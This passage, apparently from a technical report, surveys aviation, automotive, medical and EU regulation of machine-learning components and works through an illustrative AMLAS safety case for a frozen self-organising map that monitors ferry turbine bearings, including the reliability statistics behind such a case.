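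EASA is also revising the concept paper. The proposed third issue, published in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The second issue remains the latest that EASA has finalised.

An applicant in Europe seems unlikely to avoid these requirements by presenting a frozen map as an ordinary lookup table, because Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives clustering as an example of the machine learning that needs guidance.

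### Taking a map through EASA's steps

EASA and the York researchers both draw their processes for learned components as a W, but the steps differ. In EASA's process, the applicant sets requirements, prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it, then converts the model into working software and verifies that too. The table lists the main steps for which a frozen map already has suitable evidence.

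| Step | What EASA asks for | Evidence for a frozen map |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Ranges for the operating conditions, and detection of inputs outside the data's normal range | Sensor limits and distance to the best-matching unit |
| Data preparation | A record of scaling, missing values and outliers | Scaling that engineers freeze and check with the prototypes |
| Stability of the training | The effect of changes in the data and starting values | Bootstrap resamples and repeated runs |
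| Stability of the model | The effect of sensor noise across all approved conditions | Robustness radii and linear programmes |
| Conversion to software | The effect of any change made to the model after training | Comparison of each prototype's shift with the half-gap bound |

For a frozen map with flat borders, linear programmes can check robustness across the whole range of approved inputs. This is more than EASA expects of formal methods. The agency calls them promising but says that, in current research, they appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only the surroundings of chosen inputs.

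Data requirements are harder to meet. EASA asks for separate training, validation and test sets, and for unsupervised learning only the test set needs labels. But a fault classifier also needs labels to name its prototypes. If a developer used the same 200 inspected engines to name the prototypes and to test the map, the test would not be independent. The developer therefore needs two labelled sets, which is expensive because the labels come from workshop inspections.

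One of EASA's suggested checks for missing data could mislead the developer of a self-organising map. The developer plots the data along its two or three main directions of variation and looks for uneven coverage. EASA says that a cluster or an empty space may indicate incomplete data, and that the remedy may be to thin out the cluster or fill the space. In engine data, a gap between healthy and damaged records may be what the map has to find. Thinning out a cluster would also move the map's prototypes, because they follow the density of the data. An expert has to decide which gaps are real and which come from missing data before anyone changes the data.

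EASA assumes that unsupervised learning has a cost function, a number that shows whether training has settled, and wants records of how this number changed. Erwin and colleagues proved that Kohonen's original rule has no such function for continuous data. An applicant could use Heskes and Kappen's version of the rule, which has one. The recorded value would still jump whenever the neighbourhood radius changed, because each radius has its own function, and the applicant would have to explain the jumps. Quantisation error is easier to record, but training doesn't directly reduce it while the neighbourhood is wide.

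The generalisation bound, EASA's main reason for the Level D limit, is worth working out. One standard formula in the concept paper says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The gap is the difference between the error rate in training and the error rate in service. The number of training examples is n, and d measures how flexible the type of model is. For maps with 100 prototypes, eight readings and two possible labels, d is at least about 800. With δ at 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 21 percentage points for 100,000 examples and 2.8 points for ten million. A map trained on unlabelled data has no training error rate to start from.

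EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large models and allows bounds based on testing instead. These don't depend on the model's flexibility. With 10,000 independent labelled test examples, the true error rate is at most about 1.2 points above the measured one, with 95 per cent confidence:

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) = 0.012

This formula is the same whether or not the training data had labels. For a frozen map with a good test set, EASA's limit therefore looks stricter than its stated reason justifies. The test examples must be independent, though, and 10,000 flights by 50 engines give much less information than 10,000 flights each by a different engine.

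### Clustering on the ground

Many self-organising maps are used only on the ground, so the rules for tools matter too. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unverified output for a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

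An airline could easily misapply this. A mechanic who inspects every engine a map flags verifies the alarms but not the "healthy" labels on the other engines. If the airline inspects those other engines less often because of their labels, the tool should need qualification.

### The industry standard

Since 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They began with *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which reviews existing standards and sets out what a new one would need.

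*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on the draft, summarises the two main concerns about learned models: people can't directly understand them, and can't trace their details to the functions they have to perform. Only the second applies fully to a map with readable prototypes.

The first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before service, and only at Level C or below. It therefore excludes ordinary self-organising maps, which are unsupervised, and any map that learns in flight. A second edition will add more techniques, but the only one named in the presentation is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

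The first ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents should follow in June 2027. Even after publication, an applicant with an unsupervised map would have to agree a separate method with the authority.

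### The American position

The FAA's roadmap of July 2024 uses the distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI described earlier. It doesn't distinguish supervised from unsupervised learning or set a separate limit for the latter. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen systems, although it needs new ways to show compliance. Its first guidance is to cover artificial neural networks in uses where a failure would do little harm. That guidance could include self-organising maps, since they are neural networks.

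In 2024, the FAA thought authorities might agree within three to five years on methods for frozen systems in more critical uses. Systems that learn in service are a lower priority, and the FAA expected them to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. They may need new regulations, for example to require repeated certification as they change.

The roadmap is more permissive about a self-organising map on a small drone than on an airliner. The FAA says that Level D may be enough for a small uncrewed aircraft, even where a failure could cause loss of control, since nobody is on board. It plans to gain experience on these and experimental aircraft before moving to passenger flights. A small drone's engine controller would be a sensible first use for a map, but good results there would be little evidence of how it would perform under the temperatures and wear in a large jet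 engine.

Applicants currently negotiate the evidence for each project with the FAA through "issue papers". The agency is also studying a more general approach called Overarching Properties, and Paul, Prince and colleagues describe one version in a report by GE for the FAA. The developer has to establish three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what people actually need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined.
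- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest property to show for AI. It is easier to show for a frozen map, because an engineer can list all the map's outputs and prove which inputs can produce each one. For example, if no requirement explains prototype 37, the engineer can still show that its label never appears within normal take-off limits. Intent is harder to establish for a map, because somebody still has to decide which groups of engines matter.

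### IEC 61508 and the safety bag

Many industries have adapted IEC 61508, the general safety standard, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A continuously operating system must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

The standard's tables of software techniques include AI used for "fault correction". They make no recommendation about it at SIL 1 and list it as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Reconfiguring a system while it runs gets the same ratings. A developer can still use a technique rated "not recommended" but has to justify the choice. The AI entry covers only fault correction. It applies to the fuel computer's sensor check, which replaces a failed reading with an estimate, but arguably wouldn't apply to a map that only reported the fault.

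The standard's first edition calls the separate monitor described in the previous section a safety bag, and the second edition calls it a diverse monitor. It runs on an independent computer and has its own specification. It only has to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, not that they are correct.

Because the monitor carries most of the safety requirement, a learned map inside a safety bag can be held to a lower one. A map used as the monitor must meet the demanding requirement itself, which makes the "not recommended" entry more of an obstacle. At least at the higher levels, it is therefore better to put a map inside a safety bag than to use it as one.

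For backups of this kind, the FAA asks why the simpler system isn't the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. For a fuel controller, one answer is that the backup wastes fuel or limits thrust. An applicant would have to show that the extra fuel use or reduced thrust is acceptable whenever the backup takes over, and that the benefit of the map is worth the added complexity.

### Classing a map by how well existing methods fit

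ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers a more detailed way to connect AI with functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes.

- Class I: developers can assure it with existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify other methods that fill the gaps.
- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

ISO and IEC intend the report's successor, TS 22440, to add requirements to this guidance. The report also classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety, from systems that make safety decisions automatically to systems that can't affect safety. The same self-organising map can therefore need very different evidence when it is used in a fuel controller than when it is used in a maintenance report.

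The program that runs a frozen map belongs in Class I, because it is a short loop that ordinary methods can verify. The prototypes and their labels fit Class II better. Existing standards give no method for showing that the training data were adequate, but developers can combine data checks, geometric proofs and labelled tests. A very small map, with two readings and six prototypes for example, might qualify for Class I as a whole, because an expert could justify every prototype by hand, as with an ordinary table.

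If a deep network turns images into features for the map, the class depends on whether anyone can verify that network. A map that learns freely in service belongs in Class III, because nobody can predict what it will become. York's fixed limits might bring a map with one or two inputs into Class II, but only for the claim that its output stays within those limits. A new proof method could also move a technology from Class III to Class II.

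### Road vehicles

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) connects AI with the existing standards ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A self-organising map can have both problems. A memory error that changes a stored prototype is a fault. A map that mistakes harmless road dust for a failed sensor because its training data included no dusty roads is inadequate even though it has no fault.

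The document sets out how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its data, test it, argue that it is safe and monitor it in service. It is a voluntary specification, so following it doesn't give a carmaker permission to sell a car. For a map, a problem such as a missing road condition will usually be more difficult than one such as a changed prototype, because an error check on the memory can detect the changed prototype but not the missing condition.

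### Agreeing changes in advance

Medical regulators have gone further in allowing learned software to change. In the United States, a device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The changes can be automatic, and they can differ from one hospital to another.

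Suppose a hospital monitor uses a self-organising map to recognise dangerous breathing patterns. The plan might allow the maker to retrain the map every three months, keeping the same readings, scaling and number of prototypes. A new map could replace the old one only if it detected at least 95 per cent of the dangerous episodes in a separate test set and raised no more false alarms than before.

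This is safer than unrestricted online learning because each new map has to pass a test before it affects a patient. But if the maker tries 20 new maps on the same test data and keeps the best, that map may have passed partly by luck. EASA warns of the same problem when a developer changes a model after testing it, and says a new independent test set may then be necessary. A plan that allows frequent retraining should therefore provide for fresh labelled data.

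The FAA's roadmap has no equivalent arrangement for frozen systems. Each new version needs its own assurance, although the agency says future methods should make the work proportionate to the change. For a self-organising map, software could do part of this work by rerunning every linear programme on the new prototypes overnight and reporting any forbidden output, but people would still have to review the new data and labels.

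### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across industries. Its definition of AI doesn't require a system to keep adapting, so it covers a frozen map. Amendments in 2026 changed the Act's timetable. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) notes that new rules apply from 2 December 2026, but the main duties for safety components come later.

| Where the map is a safety component | When the high-risk rules apply |
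|---|---|
| Road traffic management, or supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as lifts and medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and road vehicles | Through the rules for each sector |

The dates in the first two rows therefore do not determine when the requirements apply to a jet engine. The Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA must bring the requirements into its own rules, which is the purpose of NPA 2025-07. A manufacturer that sold the same monitoring map for engines and for a power station could have to meet two timetables and produce two sets of evidence.

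The Act allows systems to keep learning in service, but their providers must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned it and included it in the first assessment. This resembles the American plan for medical devices. The Act doesn't override EASA's refusal of online learning.

### What the authorities find difficult

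Authorities want experience before they approve critical uses, but most experience comes from approved products. EASA says there is still limited operational experience with its guidance, even for supervised learning. The FAA hopes to gain experience by starting with low-risk projects. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress requested in 2018, found that existing practice doesn't address the assurance that learning from data requires.

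Regulators are short of AI expertise. The FAA says it can't rely on its conventional aviation experience to oversee AI. By 2024 it had hired a chief AI adviser and several certification specialists who had worked with AI, and it planned to train other staff. EASA advises authorities elsewhere to ask what they can review themselves and what may need an independent assessor. A self-organising map would be easier for a small authority to assess than a deep network, because an engine specialist can read its prototypes and a short program can check its proofs. But the specialist would also need to understand sampling and clustering to judge the data.

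There is no agreed standard for how well a learned component must perform. EASA leaves applicants to define acceptable levels of stability and robustness for each use. It also says that judging whether a data set is complete takes extensive expert work, case by case. The FAA doubts that one guideline on evidence could suit every application. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA also leaves the choice of tools and processes open. This freedom is reasonable because a map that advises a mechanic needs less accuracy than one that controls fuel. However, an applicant can spend a year proving a robustness radius and then learn that the authority wanted a larger one.

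The rules also differ between bodies. In European air traffic control, software levels run from SWAL 1 (the strictest) to SWAL 4. EASA doesn't accept machine learning at SWAL 2, but the draft industry standard covers it at that level. EASA accepts unsupervised learning at SWAL 4, while the draft standard excludes it.

EASA and the FAA describe AI differently. EASA has a category for "human-AI teaming" and requires an assessment of ethics. The FAA says AI is a tool and can't be a copilot or part of a crew, and its roadmap leaves out ethics except where it affects safety. An applicant who wants approval from both agencies may have to write two different arguments about the same map. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies' leaders will regularly review their work on certification and flight-deck automation, which may reduce these differences.

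### Precedents

No certified product is publicly known to rely on learned clustering for a safety function. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because manufacturers seldom publish the algorithms in their approved products. The closest known case is NASA's monitor for the Space Station's cooling system, an advisory tool that NASA certified for its own use.

The nearest precedent in civil aviation may be ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The FAA says machine learning helped develop the risk models in ACAS X. Like the prototypes of a frozen map, those models are large tables of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. But engineers computed the tables from an explicit model of how aircraft move and how heavily to penalise a collision, so they can trace a score back to stated assumptions. The values in a map come from recorded flights, so its developer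 has to justify the choice of those flights instead.

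## Building a safety case for a frozen map

To turn proofs, test reports and training records into a safety argument, a developer has to state what each one supports, and an authority has to be able to find the gaps. The University of York, where Kurd, Kelly and Austin designed their constrained map, has since published a general method for this work. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides it into six stages, each of which ends with a section of the written safety argument.

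AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled data before they enter service. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says AMLAS needs further work before it suits unsupervised tasks. A frozen map is a fairly easy case because, once people have labelled its prototypes, it works as a classifier and a team can test it like one.

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A company runs 20 fast ferries, each with two gas turbines. Once a second, software turns the signal from a vibration sensor on each turbine into eight readings, one for each frequency band. A frozen 10-by-10 map then returns "normal" (70 prototypes), "inspect" (18) or "shut down" (12). If at least eight of ten successive answers are "shut down", the control system stops the turbine. The example uses a ferry because European aviation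 rules would not currently allow such a map in this role on an airliner.

| AMLAS stage | Main evidence for the ferry | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Hazard analysis, description of the ferry and its routes | The map's share of the ferry's safety requirements is clear |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits, reviewed by turbine specialists | A map within these limits does its share |
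| 3. Data | Data requirements, collection log, checks on the data | The data are good enough to train and test the map |
| 4. Learning | Development log, internal test results | The team chose and trained the map sensibly |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests and proofs | The map meets each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the ferry's own computer, monitoring plan | The map still meets the requirements on board |

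The stages overlap, and a failed test in stage 5 can send the team back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

### Sharing out the risk

The hazard analysis lists two ways the map could hurt people. If it misses a failing bearing, the turbine could burst and throw blades into the engine room. If it stops a healthy turbine in a narrow channel, the ferry could lose steering power and run aground. Paterson and colleagues describe the same pair of hazards in a published AMLAS case for a wildfire alert system, which could miss a real emergency or report a false one.

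Suppose a bearing starts to fail once in 10,000 running hours, and the company wants at most one burst in ten million. The turbine already has a conventional trip, a switch that stops it when total vibration gets too high, and this catches 99 of every 100 failing bearings. Hawkins and colleagues let developers count such non-learned backups when they set the requirements for the learned component. The map then has to catch nine in ten of the faults that the trip misses:

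1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

The last factor applies only to the quiet faults that the trip misses. A map that caught 99 per cent of all failing bearings could still miss every one with a quiet fault.

For the other hazard, the company accepts one needless shutdown in 100,000 running hours. It also adds a simple interlock that prevents the map from stopping a turbine when the other is already off. Without the interlock, a storm that shook both turbines in an unfamiliar way could leave the ferry with no power. The drawback is that the last running turbine then depends on the trip and the crew.

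### Requirements a team can check

In stage 2, the team turns these duties into limits on the map itself. This is hard because people know what they want from the component but can't write it down completely, a problem Hawkins and colleagues call a "semantic gap". For example, nobody can list every vibration pattern that means a failing bearing. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) also warns that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit machine learning. AMLAS asks for at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, and the ferry team writes four requirements.

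1. The map detects at least nine in ten of the bearing faults that the trip misses, early enough to stop the turbine safely.
2. It causes at most one needless shutdown in 100,000 running hours.
3. It never returns "shut down" while all eight readings are within their normal limits.
4. An error of up to 3 per cent in every reading never changes "shut down" to "normal".

The fourth requirement allows such an error to change "shut down" to "inspect", because a mechanic would still look at the turbine. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar distinction for road signs, where reading a 40 mph limit as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70.

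The first requirement counts faults rather than readings because the map's errors on readings from the same bearing are unlikely to be independent. Paterson and colleagues' worked example counts video frames instead, and requires a car's camera system to detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. If the map were right on 95 per cent of readings and its errors were independent, at least eight of ten answers would be right 98.8 per cent of the time. But successive readings from one bearing usually fall in the same cell, so if one answer is wrong, the other nine probably are too.

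A map that meets the third requirement can't detect any fault that keeps all eight readings within their normal limits. The turbine specialists therefore have to compare those limits with known faults before they approve the requirement.

### Data and training

AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divides them into three sets. Developers build the model with the first and test candidate models on the second. A separate team collects the third, the verification data, aiming to make the model fail, and keeps its details from the developers. The ferry company keeps all the readings from each turbine in one set, because otherwise the map could do well in the test just by recognising the turbine.

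Healthy data are plentiful, since forty turbines each running 5,000 hours a year produce 200,000 hours of records annually. Quiet faults are rare. At the rates above, the fleet has about 20 failing bearings a year and the trip misses one every five years, so the company would need 150 years to collect 30 quiet faults. It therefore damages 75 bearings on purpose and runs them on a test rig, using 30 to train the map and label its prototypes, 15 for the developers' own tests and 30 for verification.

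The labels need care too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which an eye-disease model made 30 per cent fewer errors after its developers had three specialists discuss each disagreement until they agreed, instead of voting. Two mechanics who disagree about a worn bearing should also discuss it until they agree, and the log should record why they chose the label.

In stage 4, the developers train 20 maps from different starting values and test each on the 15 rig faults set aside for them. Several pass, and the developers choose one that recognises faults earlier but sends more healthy turbines for inspection, because an inspection takes only a morning. The development log records this choice, the settings and the rejected maps, as evidence for a process argument rather than a product argument.

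### What clean tests can show

Suppose a component fails each independent test with probability p. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is encouraging for the ferry. If the map causes no needless shutdowns in 300,000 hours of healthy records, the upper limit on their rate is one in 100,000 hours, which meets the second requirement. The fleet produces that many hours in 18 months. If the map also detects all thirty quiet faults, the upper limit on its miss rate is about one in ten, which just meets the first requirement. Both limits assume independent tests, which is doubtful because the records come from the same 40 turbines and the faults were made on one rig.

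The rule requires far more failure-free hours for the most critical systems. A limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Two papers from 1993 made this problem widely known. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

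Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion but defended the target of one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a given critical system still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Fixing bugs during testing helps less and less, because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program to the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that target would alone have taken 340,000 years.

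Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. The company's shortage of damaged bearings still limits its testing, even though a frozen map seems to qualify for the exception because it keeps no information from one reading to the next and a laptop can process a day of readings in under a second.

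### Ways round the limit

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, so one reply is to count prior evidence. Suppose reviews and proofs have made them 90 per cent sure that a program has no fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability p per hour. After n clean hours, the expected failure probability is

0.1·p·(1 − p)^n / (0.9 + 0.1·(1 − p)^n)

This is at most about 0.04/n for any value of p, so reaching one in a billion takes about 39 million failure-free hours, or 4,500 years. That figure comes from an expected value, not a 95 per cent limit, so it is only roughly comparable with the 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also conclude, in general terms, that combining evidence raises the level engineers can justify, but not by enough. Engineers would also have to justify the 90 per cent. It might be reasonable for the short loop that finds the best-matching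 unit, but it is hard to defend for the labels, because some damaged bearings will always look healthy.

Proof is better than testing where it applies, because it covers every input in a region and needs no assumption about how often each occurs. For the third requirement, the ferry team runs one linear programme for each of the 12 "shut down" cells. For the fourth, it runs one for each pairing of the 70 "normal" cells with the 12 "shut down" cells, or 840 in total. Each programme searches for two sets of readings, one in each cell, that differ by no more than the permitted error. Suppose three programmes find such readings, all involving prototype 41. The team changes that prototype's label from "normal" to "inspect", repeats the proofs and tests, and accepts a few more inspections.

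Hawkins and colleagues warn that a robustness proof can be correct but useless. For example, proving that an image classifier tolerates a small change in every pixel does little to show that it will work in rain. The ferry's 3 per cent is more meaningful because it comes from the sensor's data sheet. But no proof about the cells can show that the labels are right, so the tests on damaged bearings are still necessary.

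The third common reply is redundancy. If two channels each miss one fault in 10,000 and fail independently, both miss the same fault only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can confirm such independence, because showing a joint failure rate that low would again take about 300 million tests. Experience with separately written programs is also evidence against independence. On the ferry, the trip needs its own vibration sensor, for the same reason as the monitors described earlier.

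Engineers should still quantify reliability where they can. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that they can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and argues that developers who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. The ferry's rate of needless shutdowns seems to be another such case, because the target is modest and the data exist.

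### On board

Stage 6 tests whether the map still works as part of the ferry. The team repeats the verification tests on the control computer, which may store the prototypes with fewer digits. The map then runs for a season in what Hawkins and colleagues call shadow deployment. It receives live readings on every ferry, but the trip and the crew continue to make the decisions. This adds about 100,000 hours of new records, including weather the old records may lack.

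AMLAS also requires a log of the errors the team expects and how the system should respond to each. For example, a dead vibration sensor gives readings close to zero. The nearest prototype may well be that of a smoothly idling turbine, so the map returns "normal". The logged response is to check, outside the map, whether the vibration is too low to be possible at the turbine's power. A runtime monitor also measures the distance to the best-matching unit and alerts the crew that the map's answer is unreliable when that distance exceeds a threshold set from the shadow season.

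Some problems appear only in the way people use a system. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers hadn't foreseen this and had to reopen their hazard analysis. The ferry company should therefore review both how often the map is wrong and how crews and mechanics use it.

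### Where the example is weakest

The rig faults are the most doubtful evidence. A notch cut into a bearing may produce sharp, regular clicks, while natural wear can begin as a faint roughness across several bands. The map could catch all 30 notches and still miss most worn bearings. The company can compare the rig recordings with the few natural faults it has, and strip down some turbines that the map classifies as normal. Until it does, the 30 out of 30 result supports only a claim about notched bearings. The healthy data have a similar weakness if all the ferries run on sheltered routes and the company plans to send one into open sea.

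The clusters may also reflect something other than damage. Suppose most of the natural faults in the training data come from one old ferry whose hull vibrates at an unusual frequency. Some "shut down" prototypes could represent that hull's vibration. The map would then label healthy turbines on the old ferry as failing and miss the same faults on other ferries. To check for this, the developers can leave out one ferry at a time, retrain, and test whether each retrained map still detects the omitted ferry's faults. A specialist can also examine the 12 "shut down" prototypes and work out which part of a turbine vibrates in the frequency bands they represent.

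Preprocessing is the easiest of these to forget, because the geometry starts from the eight finished readings. A bearing's vibration changes frequency with shaft speed, so the software has to correct for speed before it sorts the signal into bands. Suppose a faulty bearing vibrates at 590 hertz and the band ends at 600. If the speed sensor reads 2 per cent low, the software places the vibration at 602 hertz, in the next band. One reading loses most of its value and another gains it, a much larger change than the 3 per cent in the proof. The team has to test the whole chain from the raw signal to the shutdown command, and verify the speed correction as ordinary safety-critical software.

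### After retraining

Developers may later replace a frozen map with an updated one. Hawkins and colleagues require them to repeat the deployment stage for every update, but how much of the earlier evidence remains valid depends on the change.

| Change | What the team has to redo | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel one prototype | Tests and proofs that involve its label | Training record, other results |
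| Retrain on another year of data | Checks on the new data, labels, all proofs and tests of the map | Hazard analysis, requirements, tests of preprocessing, old recordings |
| Fit a new type of vibration sensor | Preprocessing tests, data checks and probably the map itself | Hazard analysis, most requirements |
| Use the same map on a ferry with one turbine | Hazard analysis, requirements and any tests of stricter limits | Proofs about the cells |

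In the last row, the map hasn't changed and every proof about it is still valid. But a needless shutdown now leaves the ferry without power, so one every 100,000 hours may be far too many.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why changes to critical software are so expensive. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. A frozen map partly avoids this problem. Each of its answers depends only on the current reading, so the company can run the new map on all its old recordings in a few hours. It can also find every region where the old and new maps disagree by solving at most 10,000 linear programmes, one for each pair of old and new cells. Specialists can then concentrate on the regions where the answer has changed from "shut down" to "normal".

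Replaying old recordings tests the map only under the conditions they contain. The company may also need new verification faults. If the developers add a missed fault to the training data, the new map may learn to handle that one example without handling others like it, as Hawkins and colleagues point out. The company then has to damage more bearings in the same way to get new examples for verification.

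### Cost, skills and acceptance

AMLAS produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence. Ready-made argument patterns save some writing but don't supply data. If each damaged bearing costs 20,000 euros to prepare and run, the ferry's 75 cost 1.5 million, and a requirement to catch 99 in 100 quiet faults would need about 300 bearings for verification alone. For a small fleet, it may be cheaper to improve the trip or replace bearings more often. The hazard analysis should consider these options before anyone trains a map.

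People with the right skills are also hard to find. When researchers applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the first two stages were a significant challenge. Doctors, safety engineers and machine-learning developers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the software could lead to them. The ferry company similarly needs one person who understands bearings, another who understands clustering and a third who can tell when the first two use "fault" differently.

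Even a good case may not win approval. AMLAS is guidance, so nobody has to accept a safety case because it follows AMLAS. Lloyd's Register Foundation helped fund it, but a ship surveyor can still ask for something else. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, has published its own objectives for autonomous systems and mapped them to those of AMLAS. It says its own objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and are not yet "proven through use".

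The status of statistical evidence is also unsettled. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, although it describes very high reliability as difficult to demonstrate this way. Ladkin (2024) calls statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. A developer should therefore agree with the assessor on what will count as evidence before paying for the bearings.

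### The danger of arguing for safety

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because a team that has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic, prefers analysis that looks for ways a system could be unsafe. A well-known example of the problem is the British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

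This could happen on the ferry. Suppose the verification team tests 31 damaged bearings and the map misses one. An engineer finds that the sensor bracket was loose, calls the run invalid and reports 30 out of 30. The limit on missed faults is then just under 10 per cent and the map passes, whereas including the run would raise the limit to about 14 per cent and the map would fail. Brackets also come loose at sea, so the excluded run may have been the most realistic of the 31.

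Defenders reply that the bias comes from people, not the format. A team can fill in a checklist just as complacently, and an outsider can at least see from a written argument which claims to attack. The Nimrod review recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer rather than abolishing them. AMLAS adds some protection by having separate people verify the model by trying to break it, and by requiring teams to state their assumptions. The company could go further by deciding in advance when a test run may be excluded, and by paying an outside engineer to write the case against the map.

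This reply is only partly convincing. The AMLAS pattern still starts from the claim that the component meets its safety requirements, and a hurried team can fill in the blanks beneath it without much thought. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. Whether the outside engineer's objections change anything depends on who can delay the launch, and the company should decide who that is before the tests begin.
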